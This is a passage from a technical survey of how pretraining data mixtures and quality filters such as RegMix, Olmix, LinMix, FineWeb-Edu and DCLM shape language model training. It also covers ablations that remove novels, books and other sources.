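L_i is the loss on held-out text of kind i, and c_i is the part of that loss that changing the mixture cannot remove. The coefficient t_ij describes how training on domain j affects the loss on text of kind i. It is negative if the training lowers that loss and positive if it raises it.

To test the formula, the researchers trained models on 32 mixtures of GitHub code, Books3 and web pages. They fitted the formula to 24 mixtures and used it to predict the losses for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Guessing the middle of the observed range would have given errors of 0.876, 0.133 and 0.105.

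When Ye and colleagues sorted The Pile into five broad kinds of text, the fitted coefficients showed that most pairs had little effect on each other, although dialogue helped with internet text, and code and mathematics made the model worse at prose. The loss on each kind depended mainly on how much of that kind the model was trained on. This helps explain why tests like Olmo 3's, none of which measured story writing, favour other kinds of text.

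The predicted loss on a whole evaluation set is a weighted average,

$$L(w) = \sum_i s_i L_i(w)$$

where s_i is the share of the evaluation set made up of text of kind i. If a developer doesn't know these shares, the procedure can estimate them along with the other parameters.

Fitting the mixing law directly on large models would take too much compute, so Ye and colleagues extrapolated from small ones. They trained models of 70 million to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, for 30 billion tokens each. For each mixture, they predicted the loss after longer training, then the loss of a larger model, and fitted the law to those predictions. They used the fitted law to choose weights for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open corpus. This model needed 73% of the steps to match one trained on the default weights.

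*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later found that existing methods often set the parameters of their mixing laws inaccurately, which explained their inconsistent results. The law above holds for only one model size at a time. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) proposes laws that account for a model's capacity, and reports higher benchmark accuracy with less computation on models of up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token.

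### RegMix

RegMix replaces the extrapolation with an assumption that its paper calls rank invariance, which is that if one mixture beats another in small models, it will also do so in large ones. A proxy model then only has to rank the mixtures correctly, even if its losses are far higher than a large model's.

Liu and colleagues trained 512 models of 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, using 17 domains of The Pile still available after the copyright removals. They fitted the results with a linear regression and with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. To choose a mixture, they scored many random candidates with the fitted function and averaged the 100 best. Scoring a million candidates took less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor.

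The main test used 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens of a mixture not used to fit the regression. The rank correlation between the models' predicted and actual order, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.97 for LightGBM and 0.88 for the linear regression. Adding proxy models improved the predictions more than training each one for longer. Training 512 models on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 models on 0.8 billion each.

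Liu and colleagues had the regression predict the loss on Pile-CC, The Pile's general web pages, because across the 64 large models this loss tracked scores on most benchmarks better than the loss on Wikipedia did. With the resulting weights, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.1 with The Pile's default weights and 46.8 with DoReMi's. The DoReMi weights were at a disadvantage because the team had to rescale them from 22 domains to 17.

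A model trained only on Pile-CC also scored 46.8, so using web pages alone gave about three quarters of RegMix's improvement over the default weights. This is consistent with the high weight DoReMi puts on web pages, and it weakens the case for a complicated mixture of books, papers and forums, at least on these benchmarks.

RegMix argues that simple formulas can't capture how domains interact. It plots each domain's loss against that domain's own weight, and many of the plots show no clear pattern. This is evidence against formulas that use a single weight, but the mixing law of Ye and colleagues uses the weights of all the domains. Olmix makes a fairer comparison by fitting both kinds of function to the same proxy runs.

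### Which version of the procedure works best

Chen, Murray and colleagues tested the choices that earlier researchers had built into their methods without much explanation. They divided a web corpus into 24 topics, trained target models of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and measured bits per byte on 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and question answering.

**Proxy size.** Models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures in much the same order as the large models, with a correlation of about 0.89, but for models with 1 million parameters the correlation was only 0.73. The lower figure seems to contradict RegMix, but Chen, Murray and colleagues found in RegMix's code that its "1M" models had closer to 15 million parameters. Liu and colleagues had not counted the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large part of a very small model.

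Of the functions compared, the exponential law gave the best predictions overall and the best final mixture. LightGBM needed more than the 118 runs available in that comparison, while another formula did best with only 25. Earlier papers may have disagreed about the best function because they used different numbers of runs. The number of runs the exponential law needed grew in proportion to the number of domains. The researchers recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs for m domains, or 75 for 24 topics.

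They also found that the best weights according to the fitted function didn't produce the best large model. Adding a small penalty for departing from the natural shares produced a better one, because the unpenalised weights depended too much on errors in the function.

**Changing domains.** Olmo 3's developers reused earlier results when they added data. Olmix does this by fixing the proportions among the unchanged domains and treating them as a single domain. Suppose three domains have weights of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the developer adds a fourth. If new proxy runs give the old group 40% and the new domain 60%, the final weights are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Over five updates ending in 64 domains, this method took 216 proxy runs instead of 832 and kept 95% of the improvement over natural shares. It works less well when old and new domains affect the same tasks. After adding a collection of code,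 for example, it is better to recalculate the weight of web pages about software as well.

Most of these experiments involved a few dozen domains. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) used 288, made by dividing web pages by topic and format. They trained 1,024 proxy models, more than the 867 the Olmix rule would require. When they drew mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, none of the functions they tried reached a rank correlation above 0.39.

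The random mixtures were too similar because most domains were so small that a mixture could not depart far from the natural shares without exceeding a cap. LinMix therefore uses extreme mixtures. It puts the domains in random order and raises each one's weight to its cap in turn until the weights add up to 100%, leaving the rest at zero. The next proxy run uses the reverse order. If four domains each had a cap of 50%, every proxy model would train on only two of them.

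With such varied mixtures, a linear function is enough:

$$f(w) = \sum_k \beta_k w_k$$

The coefficient β_k measures the value of domain k for the chosen test. The developer builds the final mixture by sorting the domains by this value and filling each one to its cap, starting with the highest. With 288 domains, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on LinMix's weights scored 61.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, compared with 55.0% for the best earlier method. With 24 domains, the lead was half a point, which could easily be chance because Baniecki and colleagues trained each large model once.

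### Why small experiments mislead about small sources

Rank invariance is most doubtful for domains that a long training run must repeat. If a collection of 100 million tokens has a weight of 10% in a run of 8 billion tokens, the model goes through it eight times. In a trial with a sixteenth as many tokens, the same weight means only half a pass, so the trial can't reveal any harm from repetition.

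In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They mixed web pages with one small collection, either 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, and tried weights at intervals of five percentage points. They judged each mixture by the model's loss on held-out text from the small collection. The trial and the full run used the same model, so only the length of training differed.

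For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best weight for Wikipedia differed by 85 percentage points between a trial with a sixteenth of the tokens and the full run. The best weight for a small collection falls as training gets longer, so the best Wikipedia weight must have been at least 85% in the short trial and at most 15% in the full run. For biomedical abstracts, the difference was 70 points.

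The remedy is to shrink the collection in proportion to the run. In the example above, the trial would use only 6.25 million of the 100 million tokens, so it would repeat its data eight times, as the full run does. With this change, the errors fell to 10 points for Wikipedia and 15 for the abstracts.

Extrapolating from two short runs of different lengths, without shrinking the collection, gave a similar result. It brought the Wikipedia error down to 9 points but used 19% of the full run's tokens instead of about 6%. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, shrinking the collection made the single trial worse, with an error of 55 points instead of 25. This is a concern because Olmix's proxies are the same size.

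Olmix's proxy runs are too short to show the effect of repeating text many times, but its cap of four epochs limits the harm from repetition. When Chen, Murray and colleagues loosened the cap, the weight of web pages about software rose and the weight of pages about literature fell. They conclude that literature had received much of its weight because more useful text was scarce.

### How the best weights depend on the tests

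"More useful" in that result means more useful for 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and question answering. A small example, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice of tests can matter. A developer has two domains, papers and fiction, and gives papers a weight of w and fiction 1 − w. The losses on the two kinds of text follow the mixing law:

$$L_{\text{papers}} = 2 + e^{-3w}, \qquad L_{\text{fiction}} = 2 + e^{-3(1-w)}$$

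One evaluation set consists of science questions, and the other of dialogue. Suppose the loss on the science questions is 80% of the loss on papers plus 20% of the loss on fiction, and the loss on dialogue has these proportions reversed. If s is the share that papers have in an evaluation set, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best weight for papers:

$$w^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{6} \ln \frac{s}{1-s}$$

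This is 73% for the science questions and 27% for dialogue. The table shows what the developer gives up by choosing either.

| Papers | Fiction | Loss on science questions | Loss on dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 27% | 2.18 | 2.38 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 27% | 73% | 2.38 | 2.18 |

The two domains contain the same documents in every row. Averaging the tests still requires someone to choose how many of each kind to include. With three sets of science questions and one of dialogue, the best weight for papers would be 60%.

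Real test suites involve the same decision. Olmix counts each subject in the MMLU test as a separate task, so subjects with an MMLU section have more influence on the weights. Researchers who minimise loss across domains typically count every domain equally, as in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026). In The Pile, which has 22 domains, that would give philosophy papers 4.5% of the evaluation, though they make up only 0.3% of the text.

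Baniecki and colleagues observed the reversal in practice. For one corpus of web pages, mathematics and code, they chose separate weights for HellaSwag, short programming problems (MBPP) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The weights for HellaSwag reduced the share of mathematics and code, while those for the other two tests raised the share of either code or mathematics and science. The table gives the scores of models with 4 billion parameters, each trained with the weights chosen for the test in its column.

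| Method | HellaSwag | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 63.2% | 30.4% | 21.4% |
| RegMix | 65.9% | 30.4% | 13.5% |
| Olmix | 66.7% | 30.2% | 29.4% |
| LinMix | 69.6% | 44.4% | 33.7% |

RegMix produced similar weights for all three tests. On the mathematics problems, those weights did worse than natural shares, even though they were chosen to improve results on that test.

Weights moved from one corpus to another can do better on papers but worse on books. *Chameleon* (2025), which introduces a method with a single proxy run, took the weights that Ye and colleagues had tuned for The Pile and compared them with its own on a different corpus. The weights tuned for The Pile gave a better perplexity on arXiv papers, 7.55 against 8.31, but a worse one on books, 45.06 against 39.23. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) Which set is better depends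 on how much books and papers matter.

None of these methods measures whether a domain's statements are true, so a high weight is not evidence that a domain is reliable. In one LinMix experiment with 24 web topics, the weights chosen for HellaSwag gave science pages nothing and gave four topics the maximum allowed: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. HellaSwag contains many descriptions of everyday activities, and pages on these four topics presumably help a model predict how such descriptions continue.

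Truth can affect the weights indirectly. If a domain contains many false claims about chemistry and the tests include chemistry questions, training on it should lower the score and therefore the domain's weight. False claims about subjects the tests don't cover don't lower the score, and the domain may still gain weight because its style or vocabulary resembles the test material. Even when false claims do lower the score, the method can only reduce the weight of the whole domain, including its accurate documents.

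## How quality filters change the balance of genres

DoReMi, RegMix and similar methods change the weight of whole domains, while a quality filter scores each document and discards those below a threshold. The two best-known filters for web text, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, each discard about nine tenths of it. Some genres score far better than others, so these filters also change the balance of genres, whether or not their developers intended it.

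### How developers build a quality classifier

Developers start by choosing examples of good text. They then train a classifier to distinguish this small set from ordinary web pages, score every page in the corpus, and keep a fixed fraction with the highest scores, as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of good examples and web pages, the ideal score for a document x is

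$$s(x) = \log \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where p_good(x) is the probability of x among the good examples and p_web(x) is its probability among web pages. A document scores well if it is typical of the examples and unusual for the web. In a simple classifier that adds up evidence from separate phrases, a phrase ten times as common in the examples as on the web adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the score.

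As examples of high-quality text for their filter, GPT-3's developers used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. More recent filters mostly use other kinds of text, so the same short story could pass one filter and fail another.

### What FineWeb-Edu and DCLM count as good

FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens of English web text. Its developers had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5 (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz reprint the instructions in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026). A page earns its first point for basic information on an educational topic, its third for a coherent introduction to key concepts from school curricula, and its fourth for something like a textbook chapter at grade-school level. The developers chose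 the grade-school level so that Llama 3 wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as arXiv abstracts.

The developers then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings, since running Llama 3 on the whole corpus would cost too much. Pages pass if their rounded score is at least 3, which leaves 1.3 trillion tokens. A threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The developers chose 3 as the best compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning and performance on other tests such as HellaSwag. FineWeb-Edu is still in use, and *EngGPT2* (2026) lists it among that model's training data.

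The DCLM filter comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training sets under fixed conditions. It uses fastText, a fast classifier that works from words and word pairs. Its examples of good text come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and replies for training assistants, and from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the Reddit examples pair questions with their top-voted answers. The DCLM developers keep the top-scoring 10% of documents.

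DataComp-LM also reports results for filters based on more traditional examples of good text. Its main measure is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. A model trained on the pages that most resembled Wikipedia scored 35.7, and one trained on pages resembling a mix like GPT-3's scored 37.5. The model trained on pages resembling synthetic instructions and Reddit answers scored 41.0.

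FineWeb-Edu therefore favours pages that resemble school lessons, while DCLM favours pages that resemble answers to questions. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) warns that a classifier trained on DCLM's examples may rate news articles as low quality simply because they aren't in question-and-answer form. Some developers combine the two approaches. The good examples in *MiniCPM4* (2025) include pages that a language model rated highly, the two DCLM sources and synthetic textbook text.

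### A filter as a hidden mixture weight

If a genre k makes up a share p_k of a corpus and the filter keeps a fraction r_k of it, its share afterwards is

$$w_k = \frac{p_k\, r_k}{\sum_j p_j\, r_j}$$

The denominator is the fraction of the whole corpus that the filter keeps. A genre gains weight if the filter keeps a larger fraction of it than this, and loses weight if the filter keeps a smaller one. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

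| Genre | Share before | Fraction kept | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 10% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Science | 2% | 30% | 6.1% |
| Everything else | 88% | 10% | 88.9% |

Before quality filtering, there is five times as much fiction as science text, and afterward there is slightly less fiction than science. A developer could have produced the same shares by setting mixture weights, which would have required writing them down.

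Filtering also reduces the supply of text. If this corpus had 10 trillion tokens, the filter would cut fiction from 1 trillion tokens to 50 billion. To bring fiction back to 10% of a one-trillion-token run, the developer would have to use each surviving story twice or lower the threshold for fiction. The surviving stories would also be a biased sample, because the filter keeps those most like its examples of good text.

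The formula also covers upsampling if r_k is the average number of copies. Olmo 3's developers apply quality scores within each topic, so the scores can change the balance of genres within a topic but not the balance of topics.

### WebOrganizer's topics and formats

Measuring these hidden weights requires knowing each page's genre. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, which gives every web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topic is what the page is about, and the format covers its style, purpose and place of publication.

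Fiction belongs to the format "Creative Writing", along with poems and song lyrics. The topic "Literature" covers literary criticism, linguistics, philosophy and other humanities. A short story about a football team would have the topic "Sports & Fitness". Opinion is spread over several formats, including personal blogs, comment sections (which include discussion forums) and "Nonfiction Writing" (which includes editorials). Government text has no category of its own, so an agency's press release is in the same format as a company's.

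The researchers had a small version of Llama 3.1 classify a million pages and the largest version classify another 80,000. They used these labels to train two classifiers with 140 million parameters each, which read both a page's text and its web address. The classifiers matched the largest Llama on 93.5% of topics and 91.8% of formats. These figures leave out pages where Llama was less than 75% confident, which made up 14% of pages for topics and 21% for formats. The researchers then used the classifiers to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl.

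A page's topic was a weak predictor of its format. The researchers also grouped pages automatically by similarity of content, and the groups mostly matched topics. A developer who relied on such groups would therefore tend to put a war novel together with a history of the same war.

Wettig and colleagues next used RegMix to find the best weights for MMLU, HellaSwag and both together. For each set of categories, they trained 512 proxy models with 50 million parameters each, and capped each category at 6.5 times its natural share. They also recorded the mixture that remained when they used either filter to keep only the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens. The table gives percentages of all tokens. "Literature" is a topic and the other rows are formats.

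| Category | Natural share | Fitted to MMLU | Fitted to HellaSwag | Fitted to both | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Literature | 4.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
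| News articles | 9.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

FineWeb-Edu cuts creative writing's share of the corpus by about a third, while DCLM nearly triples it. Since each filter kept 15% of the corpus overall, these shares imply that FineWeb-Edu kept about 10% of creative writing and 54% of academic writing, while DCLM kept about 43% and 27%. It isn't clear why DCLM keeps so much creative writing. One guess is that OpenHermes contains some stories and poems, since people often ask assistants for them.

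DCLM also raises the share of comment sections by half, as one might expect from its Reddit examples, and cuts that of news articles by more than half, which fits the warning about formats other than questions and answers. FineWeb-Edu more than triples the share of academic writing, even though its developers tried to stop Llama 3 from favouring very technical pages.

The fitted weights depend heavily on the test. Academic writing gets about six times its natural share when the mixture is fitted to MMLU, but less than its natural share when it is fitted to HellaSwag. Creative writing loses weight in all three fitted mixtures. Personal blogs gain weight when the mixture is fitted to either test alone but lose weight when it is fitted to both, presumably because tutorials and academic writing together then take up 37% of it. Wettig and colleagues warn that the fitted weights are sensitive to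 noise and may not suit larger models.

Other evidence also suggests that quality filters generally favour informational writing over online discussion. FineWeb-Edu's developers found that a model trained on its filtered pages predicted Wikipedia and academic papers better than one trained on FineWeb, but predicted Reddit and 4chan posts worse. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, applied a different quality classifier to more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots. Science, health and law had some of the largest proportions of pages rated high quality, while pages from online communities were mostly rated low. Pages on sensitive subjects such as war and protests also scored well, because many were careful news reports. A separate classifier rated many of the same pages as toxic, so a filter against toxic text could remove good reporting.

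### Combining filters with fitted weights

Developers can use a quality filter without accepting the balance of genres it implicitly produces. Wettig and colleagues first set the number of tokens for each combination of topic and format, then took the highest-scoring pages within each combination. A short story is therefore ranked only against other creative writing on the same topic.

Models with about 1.4 billion parameters were trained on 29 billion tokens and tested on nine multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the fitted weights for MMLU and HellaSwag together.

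| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 30.3% | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| Fitted topic weights | 31.4% | 56.2% | 53.7% |
| Fitted format weights | 31.7% | 60.9% | 53.4% |
| Fitted topic and format weights | 32.7% | 60.1% | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3% | 56.0% | 54.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter and fitted weights | 34.2% | 62.5% | 56.2% |
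| DCLM filter | 33.4% | 59.0% | 55.1% |
| DCLM filter and fitted weights | 33.8% | 63.1% | 56.1% |

Weights alone did about as well as the FineWeb-Edu filter, and adding them to either filter gave the best averages. The largest improvement was on HellaSwag, where the FineWeb-Edu filter had done worse than no classifier, probably because it removes so many pages about everyday life.

In a further experiment, the researchers copied the hidden weights each filter gives to combinations of topic and format, but drew pages at random within each combination. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's improvement in the average score and 73% of its improvement on MMLU, compared with 35% and 56% for DCLM. So most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit on these benchmarks comes from changing the balance of topics and formats, while DCLM's depends more on which pages it picks within them.

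### Whether quality means reliability

FineWeb-Edu's instructions include no criterion for factual accuracy. Llama 3 may still have given lower scores to pages with errors it noticed, but it received only an extract from each page, without the web address, so it often couldn't know who had published the page. The small model that does the filtering can read at most 512 tokens at a time, a tiny part of a book or a long report.

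DCLM's classifier has even less information for judging whether a text is true. The sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is lower" becomes false if "higher" replaces both instances of "lower", but nearly all its words stay the same. A classifier that works from words and word pairs would give the two versions similar scores. The votes on the Reddit examples don't solve this, because a popular answer can be wrong.

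To test how much style affects quality scores, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages like Wikipedia articles, keeping every fact and adding none. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the scores from two similar classifiers rose more. About 6% of the pages (7% according to the paper's abstract) passed FineWeb-Edu's threshold only after the rewriting.

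In one example, a customer's note about a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it, which begins "Ok", scored 0.52. A rewritten version, with a heading about the preparation of a notable cup of tea, scored 2.76, high enough to pass after FineWeb-Edu's rounding. Rewriting a blog post that contained a haiku raised its score from −0.04 to 1.79, though the poem itself barely changed. An accurate but informal post can therefore fail where the same information in an encyclopedic style would pass. The researchers warn that people who want to plant material in training data could exploit this.

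The original ratings are part of the problem. Students who rated 100 pages using the same instructions scored them an average of 0.77 points lower than Llama did. The researchers picked these pages from those whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller for typical pages.

The rewriting experiment changes a text's style but keeps its facts, so it does not directly test whether filters favor reliable text. A direct test would change the facts while keeping the style, or compare the scores of sources with known records of accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues made the second kind of comparison in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), using the type of filter used for GPT-3, and found that its scores did not track factuality or literary acclaim. They also found that the filter was more likely to rate American high-school newspaper articles as high quality if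 they came from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. These findings may not hold for FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, because the older filter used different examples of good text. But the concern about whose language passes extends beyond GPT-3. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites research showing that classifiers may remove good text in dialect or colloquial language.

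Filters could still make a corpus more reliable on average by changing its balance of genres. FineWeb-Edu raises the share of knowledge articles from 3.6% to 15.2% and cuts product pages from 11.5% to 4.1%. "Knowledge articles" is WebOrganizer's term for articles that are neutral in style and come from moderated or reputable sites. Both changes probably help, since encyclopedia writers have less reason to mislead than sellers do. But they don't do much to help the model tell an accurate article from an inaccurate one in the same neutral style.

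### The benchmark case for filtering

Developers defend filters by pointing to the higher test scores of models trained on the filtered text. *The FineWeb Datasets* compares two models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, and the one trained on FineWeb scored 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they scored 57% and 46%.

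*DataComp-LM* reports that a model with 7 billion parameters scored 50.8% on MMLU after training on 280 billion tokens of DCLM's filtered text, and 37.3% after the same amount of FineWeb-Edu. Adding Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, forum answers and code improved the results for three less filtered web corpora but made them slightly worse for DCLM's. On these tests, at least, a good filter can replace hand-picked sources.

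Strict filtering doesn't always help. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Gao, who found that it could lower performance on a wide range of tasks because the classifier's scores were a poor guide to how useful a text was for training. DCLM's developers, however, got better results on their main measure by keeping 10% of documents than by keeping 15% or 20%. The difference may come from the examples of good text, since DCLM's were much closer in form to the tests.

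That closeness can also amplify leaked test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a set of French and English models, found that the DCLM classifier put every question from MMLU and from the mathematics test GSM8K in the top 5% of documents. If a test question has leaked onto the web and a developer keeps only the top 5%, the question becomes about 20 times as common in the training data. The formula above gives this hidden weight from a keep rate of 100% for the test and 5% for the corpus.

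DCLM's developers checked for leaked test questions by removing passages that matched questions and answers from MMLU and HellaSwag, then training a new model. It scored slightly higher on both, so leaks seem unlikely to explain the improvement on those two tests. Practice with the question-and-answer form could still explain part of it, as with the Reddit questions in Olmo 3's midtraining.

Another filter in the DCLM experiments used PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it and comes closer to measuring a source's standing. Keeping the top 20% of pages by PageRank lowered the main score from 27.5 to 26.1, while the DCLM classifier raised it to 30.2. This is weak evidence about reliable sources, because links reflect popularity as well as trust, but it shows that pages with higher standing aren't always more useful for these benchmarks.

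Although MMLU questions have correct answers, a higher score is only limited evidence that a filter selects accurate pages. In the experiment with random pages, copying FineWeb-Edu's balance of topics and formats produced 73% of its improvement on MMLU, without any selection of better pages within them. More accurate pages within each genre can explain at most the other 27%, and clearer writing or a closer match to the test could explain some or all of that.

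## What fiction, forums and papers each contribute

Filters and fitted weights change the amounts of many kinds of text at once, so their results rarely show what a single kind contributes. To measure that, researchers run an ablation. They train two models that differ only in whether the training data includes one kind of text, then give both the same tests.

### What makes ablations hard to interpret

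It is difficult to make two models differ in only one way. If researchers take the novels out of a corpus, they must either train the second model on less text or put something else in the novels' place. Suppose the corpus has n tokens of fiction, and v is the average amount that one token of a given kind adds to the test score. The effect of including fiction is then roughly

$$\Delta_{\text{removed}} \approx n\,v_{\text{fiction}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta_{\text{replaced}} \approx n\,(v_{\text{fiction}} - v_{\text{other}})$$

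If one billion tokens of fiction raise a model's score by 2 points and the same amount of replacement text raises it by 3, an experiment that removes the fiction would measure its contribution as 2 points, while one that replaces it would measure −1 point. These values are invented, and in practice each token adds less as a model sees more of the same kind of text. Some researchers instead train a finished model further on fiction, so the resulting model differs from the original in both the kind of text it has seen and the length of its training.

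Document length causes a similar problem. Novels are long, so a model trained without them also trains on fewer long passages. A fair test of fiction would compare novels with nonfiction books.

As with fitted weights, the result also depends on the choice of test. Even two models trained on identical data differ somewhat by chance. Because training is expensive, researchers often train each model only once, so they can't tell how large these differences are.

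### Novels in BERT's training data

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) tested the effect of removing novels from the training data of BERT, the 2018 model that Google trained on BookCorpus and Wikipedia. They trained two versions from scratch on 2 billion words each. One used only Wikipedia. The other used 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from Smashwords, a self-publishing website, in proportions close to those of the original BERT.

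BERT learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token, so Roland and So tested it by hiding words in 100-word passages from articles and novels that they had kept out of training.

| Test text | Accuracy, Wikipedia only | Accuracy, with novels | Loss, Wikipedia only | Loss, with novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65% | 63% | 1.72 | 1.88 |
| Novels | 54% | 66% | 2.38 | 1.66 |

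On novels, the difference in loss is about one bit per word, so the model trained with novels typically gave the hidden word twice as much probability. On Wikipedia, it gave the hidden word about 15% less. The gain on novels is much larger than the drop on Wikipedia, and the drop may have little to do with fiction, because this model also trained on 500 million fewer words of Wikipedia. Training a third model on only the 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia would show how much of the drop comes from the missing articles.

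Even on Wikipedia, the model trained with novels did better on about two dozen words. Most of them fit what one would expect from fiction:

- **Pronouns:** "you", "your", "he", "him", "she", "her", "herself" and "them".
- **Dialogue:** "say", "asks", "what" and "how".
- **Modal verbs:** "could", "would" and the first part of "wouldn't".
- **Thoughts and bodies:** "know", "want" and "eyes".

The names "michelle" and "ronnie" were among the five words on which it did worst compared with the other model. Roland and So point out that a pronoun refers to someone the text has already introduced, so predicting it requires keeping track of people across sentences. A name in Wikipedia usually belongs to a real person, and a model trained on less Wikipedia text has fewer chances to learn who that is.

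Some of the improved words are harder to explain, including "scorer" and the signs for pounds and euros. Roland and So checked that each improvement was statistically significant, but their check covers variation between occurrences of a word, not between training runs. With only one model of each kind, a few words could have improved by luck.

The researchers also analysed 50 sentences generated by each model. About half of the Wikipedia-only model's sentences resembled official reports or natural history, including one on how many eggs a bird lays in its dummy nest. The rest resembled entries in a database of popular culture. When the training data included novels, about half the sentences contained dialogue and another quarter described what a character thought or did.

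Finally, Roland and So looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on fiction had helped most, taking one from each of 50 novelists. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all came at a turning point in the story. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and concludes that he wants to argue. Roland and So infer that BERT learned from novels how characters interact and judge each other's intentions.

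The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The phrase "clenched jaw" is common in romance novels, so a model could predict the words around it from having seen it often, without representing anyone's intentions. The comparison is also only with Wikipedia, which contains very little conversation. Forum threads, interviews or film subtitles might have improved predictions of "you" and "would" just as much.

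BERT is also a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models. Olmo 3 was pre-trained on more than a thousand times as much text, including web pages that already contain stories and conversations. Adding novels would probably teach it less than they taught BERT.

### Removing sources from The Pile

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier set of ablations that covered many more kinds of text. The researchers sorted the sources in The Pile into nine categories. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on all nine, and nine more models on all but one category, leaving out a different one each time. They then fine-tuned all ten models on Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, and tested them on 27 other question sets. The table shows the change in score compared with the model trained on everything.

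| Text removed | Share of corpus | Academic questions | Common-sense questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 26.9% | −5.9 | −8.0 | −4.8 |
| Books | 6.9% | −1.6 | −6.5 | −2.7 |
| Reddit-linked web pages | 6.9% | +0.6 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
| Biomedical papers | 14.9% | −1.5 | −5.9 | −1.2 |
| Legal text | 9.0% | +0.8 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +0.9 | −4.4 | −0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +1.2 | −5.8 | −0.1 |
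| Academic papers | 12.9% | +2.2 | −1.1 | +0.2 |
| Social text | 1.2% | +3.5 | −3.5 | +0.4 |

Removing general web pages did the most harm, even on academic questions, and removing books came next. Removing Reddit-linked pages, which made up the same share of the corpus as books, did about half as much harm, and removing nearly twice as much academic text did none on average, so the amount of text removed doesn't explain the result for books. Longpre and colleagues attribute the value of web pages and books to their variety and quality. They recommend collecting more of both and keeping as many other sources as possible.

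Books also helped the models recognise toxic language. Models trained without books scored 1.3 lower on this task, although they produced less toxic language.

Many of the smaller differences are probably noise. Removing 1.2% of the corpus improved performance on academic questions by 3.5, and removing books improved answers to questions about books by 1.0, but neither effect is likely to be real. All nine models also did worse on common-sense questions than the model trained on everything. Every source may help with common sense, but the same pattern would appear if the training run for that one baseline model happened to go well. The order of the rows is more reliable than the individual figures.

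Later experiments have cast doubt on the advice to keep every source. The DCLM results showed that adding Wikipedia, books, papers and forum answers to well-filtered web text can make a model slightly worse. Later studies give more support to the advice on books, though their methods are weaker.

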